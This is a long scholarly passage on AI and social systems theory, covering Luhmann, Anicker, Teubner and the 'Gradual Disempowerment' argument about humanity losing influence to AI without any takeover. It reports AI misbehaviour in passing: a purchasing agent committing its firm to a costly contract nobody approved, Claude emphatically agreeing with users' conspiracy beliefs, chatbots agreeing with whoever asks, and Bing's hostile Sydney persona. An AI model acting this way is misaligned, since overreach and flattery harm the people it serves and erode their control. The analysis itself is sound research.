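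To illustrate the idea, they had two chatbots, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, interpret poems written in computer code. The most contentious was Daniel Bezerra's "Unhandled Love", a few lines of C++ that define an empty object called love and throw it as an error. Nothing catches the error, so the program crashes. At first both chatbots read this as an image of overwhelming feeling. The researchers then showed each chatbot the other's interpretations, and finally passed messages between them. Gemini came to defend the crash as a sacrifice for sentiment, while ChatGPT replied that the program did not choose death but was "incapable of survival". Each began to describe the other as a type, one cold and the other romantic, and to argue accordingly, and more discussion did not bring them closer.

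Very little follows from this single conversation. Roth and Lien did not repeat it, control the chatbots' settings or try poems without code. They chose which replies to pass on and concentrated on the poem that had caused a lasting dispute. When they suggested that double contingency explained what had happened, both chatbots agreed, but Roth and Lien warn that chatbots often agree with whoever is asking. One run cannot show whether the opposing roles came from the models, the researchers' prompting or chance. Roth and Lien present the exchange only as an illustration, and it does show that two systems can answer each other at length without reaching agreement. In the plywood case, the agents did reach agreement, and their agreement was a problem for the owner.

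Calling the agent a programme also hides the fact that nobody at the firm can read the criteria inside its language model, whereas the owner could read and edit the old purchasing rules. In that respect the agent is more like the retired buyer, whose habits and contacts shaped decisions in ways that no rule recorded. Luhmann listed programmes and persons as separate limits on an organisation's decisions, and the agent partly replaces both.

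### Rules that cannot apply themselves

The buyer would have known that "as cheaply as possible" did not include a two-year commitment in a weak market, although nobody had ever written this down. Anicker bases a theory of AI on this kind of unwritten knowledge.

He starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about rules. The numbers 1001, 1002, 1003, 1004 fit the rule "add 1", but they also fit the rule "add 1 until you reach 1004, then add 10". Examples therefore do not determine which rule they follow. A rule does not determine how to apply it either, because any further rule that explained this would also need explaining. People manage to follow rules because they have learned, mostly without being able to say how, what counts as continuing correctly.

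If so, law and the economy cannot run on their codes and programmes alone. Asylum law means little until staff in a particular reception centre work out what it requires for the family in front of them. The sociologist Joachim Renn, whose theory Anicker adopts, describes a cascade in which abstract demands pass down through organisations and social circles to individuals, and people translate them into something more definite at each level. Employees can bring an office to a standstill by doing only what the rules require, which shows how much they usually add to them.

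Societies pass on this tacit knowledge through upbringing and schooling. A child learns to swim by watching and trying, and could not learn from a list of the correct angles for shoulder, elbow and wrist. Early AI researchers gave machines a similar list of rules to follow, which worked well in chess but failed where nobody could foresee every situation. Machine learning replaced the rules with examples and feedback. Anicker calls the resulting systems "socialised machines" because they acquire a skill without anyone having to put it into words.

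Anicker links the main methods of machine learning to different parts of this skill. In supervised learning, a system learns from labelled examples to apply a category to new cases, such as skin blemishes that may be cancerous. Unsupervised learning finds regularities that nobody has named yet. In reinforcement learning, a system gets only a goal and a score, and works out a strategy. Together, these methods could cover much of what people do when they apply rules, derive new ones and combine them. Anicker therefore finds the comforting belief that machines can replace people only where people already behave like machines no longer convincing.

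Anicker is most interested in how this affects power. Renn had argued that total domination reliably fails because it is inefficient. Rulers, managers and markets cannot specify everything, so they have to leave the details to the people they control. Those people use this discretion to strike compromises, and sometimes to evade orders while appearing to obey them. Anicker thinks machine learning can remove this discretion. Once a system can apply a rule, or check every case in which somebody else applied it, the power to decide what counts as correct moves from front-line workers to the people in the back office who set the targets. He considers a growing imbalance of power almost unavoidable, but he does not expect total domination, which law and politics might still prevent.

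He also expects people to find it hard to notice, because the new systems adapt to their habits instead of forcing them into a rigid scheme. He cites as evidence a survey in which 67 per cent of Germans called recommendation algorithms untrustworthy, and an estimate that 80 per cent of the films people watch on Netflix come from such recommendations. The figures describe different populations, and watching a suggested film is not a worrying form of obedience. The point about tacit knowledge does not depend on these figures.

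Anicker believes Luhmann's own theory could not have led to this argument. Luhmann tied communication so closely to human consciousness that he could only marvel at the computer. His contrast between minds and social systems also led him to overlook practical skill, which is more than thought, and he never explained precisely how function systems depend on organisations and organisations on people dealing with one another. Anicker thinks two later sociologists went wrong in opposite directions. Baecker expects a break so complete that the old concepts no longer apply. Armin Nassehi, in a 2019 book on digital society, treats digitalisation as something modern society's division into function systems had always called for, so the theory hardly needs to change. Nassehi also emphasises that digital technology lets society see patterns in itself. Anicker replies that a lender using machine learning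 never looks at the patterns and only receives a yes or no for each loan.

His criticism is fair, but the plywood order shows a weakness in his own account. A target is also a rule, and like a statute, it cannot determine how it is applied. The agent had to interpret "as cheaply as possible", so only part of the buyer's discretion passed to the owner. The owner gained some power, since no buyer can now object or delay, but the rest of the discretion went into the model, where nobody exercises it. Esposito's system that would close the factories has the same fault. Anicker's article is also purely theoretical, so evidence from real courts and welfare offices is needed to show whether discretion has moved in this way.

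### Who made the promise?

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that Luhmann and Esposito can explain how a machine's message enters communication, but not why it is correct or binding. To make a commitment, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge the commitment and impose sanctions for breaking it. A language model is not in that position, however capable it becomes. Correctness and accountability therefore remain with humans, and Fenoglio adds that an output has practical standing only if people take it up.

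The part about accountability fits the plywood order well, because the supplier would sue the firm, and suing the agent would be pointless. The part about uptake fits less well, because the deposit was transferred and the supplier reserved the wood before any person had looked at the contract. The owner is answerable for a decision that nobody at the firm made. People can thus remain responsible after losing much of their control, and a law that always names a responsible human does not by itself give them that control.

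Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position of their own. Teubner (2018), who had earlier proposed reflexive law, had already set out a way to do this in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*. He argues that people in business and elsewhere already treat some software agents as capable of acting, and that this creates three risks for which private law is poorly prepared. First, an agent may make a decision of its own, such as accepting the two-year minimum. Second, a person and an agent may work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, as when the agent interprets a vague instruction oddly. Third, several computers may jointly produce a result that cannot be attributed to the buyer's agent or the supplier's agent alone.

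Teubner wants a software agent's legal status to fit the role it plays in each case, and he rejects full legal personhood. The purchasing agent, for instance, might be able to bind the firm up to a certain sum, like an employee with limited authority, but not to own anything. A court could then ask whether the agent had exceeded that authority, and a supplier who knew the limit might be unable to enforce the second year. The details would matter, because if the status let the firm shift its losses to an agent that owns nothing, the supplier would bear them.

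Nothing in Luhmann's theory rules out an AI system taking part in law or the economy. Law determines what counts as a legal act, and it has long treated companies as persons even though they have no minds. At present the agent takes part in law under the furniture maker's name, but it needs no name to take part in the economy as long as the payment goes through.

### An agent that stays

In 2023 Anicker could still write that AI mostly extended what people do, and that reinforcement learning had produced impressive results mainly in controlled settings. Agents can now work for long periods and with one another, so their work on the plywood contract need not end when it is signed. Suppose the two agents go on to manage the contract. They change delivery dates, replace birch with poplar when birch runs short, and settle a complaint about warped boards by referring to a message from the first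 week.

In these exchanges, each message builds on earlier ones and both sides come to expect certain replies. Roth and Lien's account describes this better than Esposito's picture of a user who asks and a machine that answers, but it explains less about the people at the firm. Anicker explains why the workshop can manage for months without anyone who knows the plywood trade, and why nobody may think of hiring such a person.

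In the fifth month the owner decides this cannot go on. He or she revokes the agent's authority, which takes a minute, and the supplier's agent receives an automatic notice. The contract still has nineteen months to run, at a total of at least €475,000. A new buyer might renegotiate it, but would first have to learn which suppliers make concessions and which deliver late, and the only person at the firm who knew that has retired.

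## How could people lose influence without anyone taking control?

The furniture maker lost control of its plywood buying even though nobody tried to take control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in a similar way.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence even though each AI system may do more or less what its owner asks, and each owner may have a good reason for using it. It requires neither deliberate misuse nor a model that deceives its makers and then seizes power, though most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve one or the other. Six researchers published this argument in January 2025 and presented it that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position* (2025). They ran no experiments, so their case rests on its premises and on comparisons with history.

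### The argument in six steps

Researchers usually speak of "alignment" when an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to economies and governments too, without implying that an aligned economy is a just one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
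2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
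5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others.
6. If several systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to survive.

Explicit alignment comes from deliberate influence, while implicit alignment comes from dependence. For example, a dictator who cares nothing for children may still pay for schools because the economy needs workers who can read. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit alignment more important, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

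However, people gain influence from being needed only if they can withhold what they provide, for example by striking, resigning or emigrating. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and responded with violence. The freedom to strike, resign or emigrate depends partly on laws that earlier voters and campaigners won. Explicit and implicit alignment therefore support each other, and a society could lose implicit alignment without any AI by abolishing the right to strike.

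### An economy with less use for workers

Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as people making things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, whether or not they care about her, and she has money because somebody wants her work.

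AI could weaken people's influence over the economy by reducing their wages. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. A calculator can multiply, for example, but a person has to decide what to multiply. AI can increasingly do both, so people may have less and less work to move on to. Households would then have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. AI systems would also make more of the decisions about whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use.

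Competition could push firms to hand decisions to AI even if their managers have doubts. Suppose two freight companies use AI to plan their routes. One has dispatchers approve every route, while the other lets the AI send out the lorries itself. If the routes are nearly always good, the second company is faster and cheaper, and the first has to follow or lose customers. A company can run more copies of the software by buying more computing power, whereas a dispatcher takes years to train. It must also pay social contributions for dispatchers and obey rules on their working hours, while few such rules apply to software. Once young people expect the job to disappear, they stop training for it, which leaves companies even more reliant on AI.

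The example assumes that human checking costs more than it saves, which was not true of the plywood order. Competition will probably reduce oversight fastest where mistakes are rare or where someone else bears the losses.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, one of which is relative disempowerment, where people stay well off or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them. If output grows to 1,000 units and households buy 140, they get twice as much as before, but their share falls from 70% to 14%. Most firms would then have other customers to please, such as companies buying computing power for their own AI systems.

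In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI companies might outbid households for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable while online entertainment costs almost nothing.

Relative disempowerment is the more plausible of the two, because it requires only that the rest of the economy grow faster than household spending. Absolute disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues present as the more extreme case, also requires the price of necessities to rise faster than people's incomes, and governments to let this happen. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends.

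### Culture without a human carrier

Kulveit and colleagues include beliefs, customs and art in culture. Cultural ideas compete, and they spread when people copy them. An idea can spread even if it harms people, but until now it has needed people to carry it, so a cult that destroys all its members cannot survive. This limit weakens if AI systems can also write, recommend and pass on ideas.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, could then take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm. It is a good example of a cultural pattern that machines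 help to preserve, but it was mostly people who spread it, because they found it fascinating.

A further worry is that AI systems could invent and test new ways of holding attention much faster than people learn to recognise them. It took people decades to learn to spot spam and to notice what social media was doing to their attention. Many users will also welcome these systems because they can offer endless patience and affection, which most people cannot easily get from one another.

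### A state that can do without its citizens

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and work as officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need did much to make states more responsive to the people they ruled. They add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later.

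Oil-funded states are an example of what may happen when a government needs its citizens less. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, which are income that requires little work from most of the population. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. The government can also use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and of powerful families. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies to be in a similar position.

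This comparison has exceptions. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. So a state that stops needing its taxpayers does not necessarily turn against them. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries, and AI could reduce that need too.

The police and the army restrain a government in two ways. Soldiers may overthrow a government that mistreats the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would remove both restraints, and with good enough surveillance a government could prevent protests from starting.

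If AI systems draft and interpret the law, they may leave officials and judges less discretion. Statutes could also become so complicated that citizens need an AI system to find out what their rights are.

Governments have strong reasons to automate. They fear falling behind rival states, and software is cheaper than officials and doesn't take bribes or form factions. Citizens might notice lower crime and faster services long before they notice that ministers no longer have to listen to them.

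Kulveit and colleagues discuss courts only as part of the state. They don't examine law or research as separate systems, but say that similar arguments would apply. The parallel is looser for research, because voters can influence a laboratory's budget but not its results. Most human influence on the results comes from the people who do and check the experiments, so if AI took over that work, people would have little explicit influence to rely on instead.

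### Why one system may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the systems will keep each other in check well enough. Voters can demand regulation if firms stop serving people, and companies and newspapers can resist if a government does, but the same links can carry harmful influence just as easily. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A company that has grown rich by replacing workers could likewise lobby against laws to protect them. Luhmann's followers reach a related conclusion, that nothing at the level of society regulates how systems irritate one another.

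The tobacco companies' success was temporary. Researchers published evidence that smoking kills, and many governments eventually restricted advertising and raised taxes on cigarettes. Scientists and legislators could make this correction because they were largely independent of the industry, but it took decades and came too late for millions of smokers.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that this independence will be harder to find, because similar incentives act in every system at once. AI companies resist regulation to protect their profits, states compete over AI for economic and military advantage, and some people campaign to make their romantic relationships with chatbots respectable. None of them intends to disempower humanity. But if firms, ministries and households all have their own reasons to rely on AI, there may be no system left strong enough to correct the others.

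### Redistribution and the shifted burden

Even a remedy that works can move the problem somewhere else. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and their main example is redistribution.

Imagine a country with ten million adults, six million of whom work. Taxes on these workers supply four fifths of the government's revenue. Over fifteen years, AI replaces five million of them. The government taxes the profits of the AI companies and uses the money to pay every adult €2,000 a month. Nobody goes hungry, and many people are glad to be rid of jobs they disliked.

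Before the change, the government would have lost about 13 per cent of its revenue if a million workers had emigrated, so it had a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If a million people without jobs emigrate now, the government saves €24 billion a year. These people can no longer put pressure on the government by withholding work or taxes, but it can put pressure on them, for example by stopping payments to anyone who joins a banned demonstration. The few companies that fund the payments can also press the government by threatening to move abroad. The country has solved an economic problem in a way that makes people depend much more on the government's goodwill, while the government has less reason to treat them well.

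Citizens still have their votes. In many countries pensioners live largely on public money, yet politicians court them because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still need everybody else, and would face a general strike if they cancelled elections. No democracy has yet had almost all its citizens living largely on public money.

If every adult owned shares in the AI companies, the government would have less leverage over people than if they relied on payments from its budget, because seizing shares is harder than cutting payments.

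### Evidence from chatbot conversations

Part of the argument concerns individuals who let AI do their thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

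The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does next, the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

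Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them. In one recurring pattern, a user suspected a conspiracy and Claude emphatically agreed. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. There were also signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations that users had already acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted sending it.

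In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed. These conversations also received a higher share of positive ratings than average, so a model trained to please users could learn to disempower them. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it did not clearly favour or avoid disempowering replies.

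None of this shows whether institutions need people less. A nurse who uses a chatbot sensibly and understands her situation may still lose her job to a machine, while the hospital may be unable to run without a colleague who believes everything a chatbot tells him. If an official asks Claude how to assess a benefit claim, the transcript will not show whether a supervisor checked the answer or the claimant appealed. Sharma and colleagues leave structural disempowerment, in which AI narrows the range of actions open to people, to later research.

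They do suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI replaces people outright, people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If the humans in those teams defer too readily to the AI, the teams' work may no longer reflect anyone's values, but it could still win because it costs less.

### Are employers already doing without people?

Software development was among the safest subjects in the Claude study, but programmers may be among the first workers employers need less. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports signs that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in France and the United States, while the value the industry produces has been rising. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this pattern of more output from fewer people.

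The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It found no general loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

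Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

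Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the difference is smaller in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms, so the obvious alternative explanations do not account for it either.

Evidence from other countries is less worrying. The Banque de France (2026) found little support for fears of job losses in a survey of euro area firms. In manufacturing and services, firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This may partly be because growing firms are more likely to invest in AI. A firm can also add staff by taking customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. French firms are less optimistic about the longer term. Genre and Parpais report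 that firms in an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. It could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, population change and trade tensions with the United States. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, a later Statistics Canada study also found little sign that AI had caused a fall in youth hiring. The Bank of Canada, however, found a pattern similar to the American one. Unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than other unemployed people, but workers in those occupations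 were no more likely than other workers to lose or leave their jobs. The bank's comparison goes back to 2019, so AI can explain only part of the change.

Employers as a whole still need people, then, but in some occupations they seem to need fewer beginners. A firm that dismisses 500 employees can expect protests and perhaps a strike, but hardly anyone will object if it stops replacing people who leave, because the people it would have hired do not know that they would have been hired. They also never acquire the unwritten knowledge that made the plywood buyer so hard to replace.

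These studies cannot settle whether people are losing influence, because job counts do not measure what would stop if workers walked out. Steady employment and rising pay would not refute Kulveit and colleagues either. In a simple model they use as an illustration, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. This makes their argument hard to test at present. It would look much weaker if AI did most office work and labour still received about 60 per cent of output.

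### Shares, votes and loyal advisers

A common objection is that new technology has made people better off many times before. Kulveit and colleagues answer that it did so while economies still needed human workers. Their argument is also mainly about influence rather than welfare, and they accept that people might grow richer for a long time while losing influence. Some readers may find that acceptable. The careers charity 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but concedes in *Gradual disempowerment* that some versions of the scenario could look like a utopia.

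Others expect people to keep their influence because they will own the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power slowly, and to other people. Many stayed rich, which fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

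Ownership also gives people less control than it seems to if they cannot judge what their company is doing. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. The board could still overrule them after that, but it would rarely dare to. Many people own few or no shares, so protection of their influence would have to come from politics.

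Votes are more evenly spread than company shares, and people don't need a job to vote. Votes could protect people's influence for a long time if elections continue to change what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form while ministers rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. But ministers already rely on officials for all of this, and elections still matter. Relying on AI would be different if a new minister could neither replace the AI advisers nor find someone able to tell when they were wrong. Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind ignore conflict and resistance.

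The most hopeful objection is that AI could strengthen people. A tenant with a loyal AI adviser could understand her lease as well as the landlord's lawyer does, and a voter could find out what a 900-page bill would do to his town. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests, but they insist it is not enough for each AI system to be loyal to its user. A loyal adviser to the freight company would recommend letting the AI send out the lorries. A loyal adviser to the dispatcher would probably recommend retraining, since a dispatcher who refused to work with the AI would only lose the job sooner. The company would end up without dispatchers even though both advisers gave good advice.

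AI advisers could do more if they helped people act together. Ten thousand dispatchers cannot easily negotiate with one another, but their advisers might work out a joint offer in an afternoon and find out who would support it. The dispatchers would have to do this while the companies still needed them. Five years later, a threat to stop work would no longer worry the companies, even if the advisers had improved.

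## What do the two accounts predict when AI enters several systems at once?

Dispatchers who can no longer threaten to strike might still win in court or at the next election. Their chances depend on how AI is changing courts and governments at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal and electoral influence to weaken too. Luhmann's theory allows several answers, some of them more hopeful, but they need to be more specific before a real case could contradict them.

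Suppose a company sells an AI model that reads tenants' bank records and scores each tenant's risk of falling behind with the rent from 0 to 100. Within two years, landlords in a large city use the score to choose tenants and set deposits. The housing court uses it to decide which eviction cases to hear first, the council uses it to hand out emergency grants, and economists use it in place of an expensive survey. The same AI output has entered the economy, law, politics and science.

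### Four predictions from systems theory

Luhmann's account of irritation implies a forecast about such a score, though he made none himself. Landlords would treat the score as information about future payments, a judge would ask whether it is admissible evidence, and economists would ask whether it is accurate. Suppose a tenant shows that the model counts a disputed repair bill as unpaid rent. The judge disregards the score, economists find the same mistake in thousands of records, and the council stops using it. Landlords keep using it until it costs them money or a law forbids it. We can call this absorption, meaning that each system handles AI output by its own code and the systems can still correct one another. It works only if somebody checks the score against independent evidence, since a court that checked it with the same model might repeat the mistake.

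Separate codes do not guarantee a good result, however. With AI, a landlord can file 400 eviction claims in an afternoon and the court can decide them within a week. Even if every judgment is lawful, 400 households have to look for somewhere to live at the same time. We can call this intensification, where each system applies its own code faster and does more harm to people and other systems.

Most of the reasoning behind intensification comes from Teubner's *Expanding Europe's conflicts-law constitution*, an article on how European law could limit such harm. He describes each function system as obsessed with a single guiding idea, so that people in it always want more profit, more power or more knowledge. This drive produced much of what is best in European culture, but it also leads the economy and politics, the two dominant systems, to expand at the expense of science, art, education and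 other systems.

His example is open access, which began as a movement to make research free to read and to limit what commercial publishers could charge. The large publishers turned it into a profitable business by charging authors instead of readers, which threatens to exclude researchers who cannot pay, especially in poorer countries. Research funders made this worse by favouring big contracts with the same publishers, who are now gaining influence over how universities are run. None of this required publishers to decide which results were true, so science can keep its own code and still suffer badly from what happens in the economy.

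Teubner also discusses AI and proposes that committees assess its environmental, health, economic and social effects separately. But he does not argue that AI will speed up the expansion of the dominant systems. That is an inference from his theory, and it assumes that systems will make more decisions when each one takes fewer resources.

A third possibility is de-differentiation, in which one measure of optimisation replaces the separate codes. The judge would no longer consider whether an eviction is lawful, only whether the score is above 70. Council officials would give up their own criteria for grants, and economists would treat the score as the truth about who is in arrears.

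The closest parallel to this prediction in the literature is a warning by the legal theorist Emilios Christodoulidis, which Teubner quotes, about "the generalisation of one single logic of action", whether political, economic, scientific or legal, at the expense of others. Teubner's historical examples are the fascist and communist regimes that politicised the whole of society. A risk score belongs to no function system, and no political movement is imposing it. It could spread just because it is cheap and everyone else already has it. The prediction therefore goes well beyond what Christodoulidis or Teubner claims.

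Centralisation, by contrast, is Anicker's own prediction. As AI takes over the application of rules, discretion moves from local staff to the people who set targets. In the city, caseworkers used to decide who got a grant. Now an official in the finance department sets a threshold, and can make another 3,000 households eligible in a morning by lowering it from 70 to 65. The official need not know how the model works. Anicker points out that it is much easier to tell whether such a system produces the desired results than to explain how. The finance department can therefore keep grants within budget even if nobody there can tell a family why it was refused. Since Anicker builds on Renn's theory and rejects parts of Luhmann's, evidence of centralisation would support Luhmann only weakly.

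### Adding gradual disempowerment

Even if the score were accurate and the judge followed the law in every case, people might still lose influence. Court clerks, caseworkers and letting agents would lose their jobs and the influence that comes from being needed.

Under centralisation, some people gain the influence that others lose, whereas under gradual disempowerment people lose influence altogether. If discretion has only moved to the finance department, voters can still press the council to choose another threshold. Under gradual disempowerment, the department eventually accepts whatever threshold its AI recommends, because nobody there can judge the recommendation any longer.

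Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the change. One could record AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, or add up what AI systems spend without supervision. The complexity of legislation could roughly indicate whether citizens can still understand it. Most of these figures measure how much AI does, but not whether people can still reverse it. A firm might let AI make nine tenths of its purchases and still be able to cancel any of them the next day.

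| Prediction | Basis | Mechanism | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Inferred from Luhmann | People in each system judge AI output by that system's code | Judges, researchers or voters reject faulty output on their own grounds, and others change course | Errors persist although people in another system have the evidence and the power to act |
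| Intensification | Inferred from Teubner | Cheaper decisions let each system do more of what it already did | Decisions become faster and more numerous on the same grounds as before, and outsiders suffer more | Decisions multiply but harm to outsiders does not |
| De-differentiation | Inferred, going beyond Christodoulidis's warning | A shared score costs less than separate judgments | Where the score conflicts with law or evidence, officials follow the score | Officials regularly follow the law or the evidence instead |
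| Centralisation | Stated by Anicker | AI applies the rules, so people only need to set targets | Front-line staff overrule fewer results, while a changed target alters many at once | Staff keep overruling results, or those who set targets cannot get what they want |
| Gradual disempowerment | Stated by Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions need people less, so people have less influence | Votes, strikes and lawsuits change less and less, in several systems at once | People do little of the work for many years and still change outcomes |

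Several of these can happen together. For instance, the finance department may gain power while evictions speed up. But a judge cannot decide the same case both by the law and by a score that conflicts with it, so absorption and de-differentiation cannot both happen in that case.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to test because it may take decades. A scandal that ends with an apology and a new law shows only that people still had influence that year. A more informative test would compare organisations that now need fewer people with similar ones that don't, to see whether complaints and strikes achieve less where fewer people are needed.

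### Where the two accounts meet, and where they part

Neither account requires anyone to have plotted the outcome. The landlords want reliable tenants, the court wants to clear its backlog, and the council wants its grants to reach people before they lose their homes. Each can have good reasons to buy the score, even if none would have chosen what the city becomes as a result.

The accounts also agree that links between systems do not protect people by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call these links "agnostic to human values". A court can protect a tenant from a landlord, but the landlord can use the same court to evict the tenant. Kulveit and colleagues add that remedies other than redistribution can also shift the burden to another system. If a government regulates AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. If citizens get more power over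 the government to prevent abuse, policy depends more on opinions that AI-made media may have shaped. Luhmann's followers would expect such side effects, because people in each system respond to a measure in that system's terms.

The two accounts, however, assume different things about the world before AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions are fairly well aligned with people. Luhmann's theory gives no reason to expect this, since judges distinguish between legal and illegal whether or not people like the outcome. Teubner is more pessimistic still, because he thinks the economy and politics were already colonising weaker systems. He quotes Christodoulidis's view that this imbalance is built into global capitalism.

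The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments and economies have seized property, revoked rights and taken part in genocide. They argue that even these systems needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A limit on how badly institutions can treat people for long is compatible with a poor record. Because of the remaining disagreement, anyone studying actual cases needs to know what happened before automation. If a benefit office turned down 95 per cent of appeals before it bought any software, the fact that it still does proves little about AI.

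The two accounts also differ on operational closure. Interpreted optimistically, closure protects people, because a risk score has no legal force until a court acts on it, and a judge can refuse to. But the distinction between legal and illegal does not require a human judge. If software filed, answered and decided a claim, the result could still be a legal judgment as long as later legal acts treated it as one. Closure would then leave people exposed, because law could continue without them. Kulveit and colleagues do not use the concept, and describe influence as passing fairly easily between systems.

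The pessimistic reading of closure seems stronger. At most, closure ensures that the person or AI deciding a case will use legal criteria. Tenants also need someone who will listen to an unusual story and has the authority to act on it. Whether they get one depends on how a particular court staffs its hearings.

### Can a theory with opposite predictions be wrong?

Luhmann's followers can call it absorption if judges reject the score and de-differentiation if judges obey it. A theory that fits every outcome can't explain why one happened rather than another. Leydesdorff (2009) makes this objection in *Luhmann Reconsidered*, using a story the philosopher Karl Popper told about the psychoanalyst Alfred Adler. In 1919 Popper described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, although he had never seen the child, and said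 he was confident because he had seen a thousand such cases. Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to the thousand.

People who use sociology to design AI systems run into the same difficulty. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) bases its institutions for an economy of AI agents on the theory of Parsons, Luhmann's teacher. It presents this choice as a useful guide rather than a falsifiable claim, and accepts that Luhmann's theory might have led to a different but equally defensible design.

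A theory can predict opposite outcomes if it also specifies when to expect each. Physics explains why a log floats and a stone sinks, and one can measure their densities before putting them in water. Luhmann offers no such measurement, so one has to add conditions to his theory. Plausibly, absorption requires people who have evidence independent of the AI system, the authority to reject its output, and enough time to do so before the damage is done. One can check these conditions before knowing how a case ended. If courts that met them followed faulty scores as often as other courts, the amended theory would be wrong.

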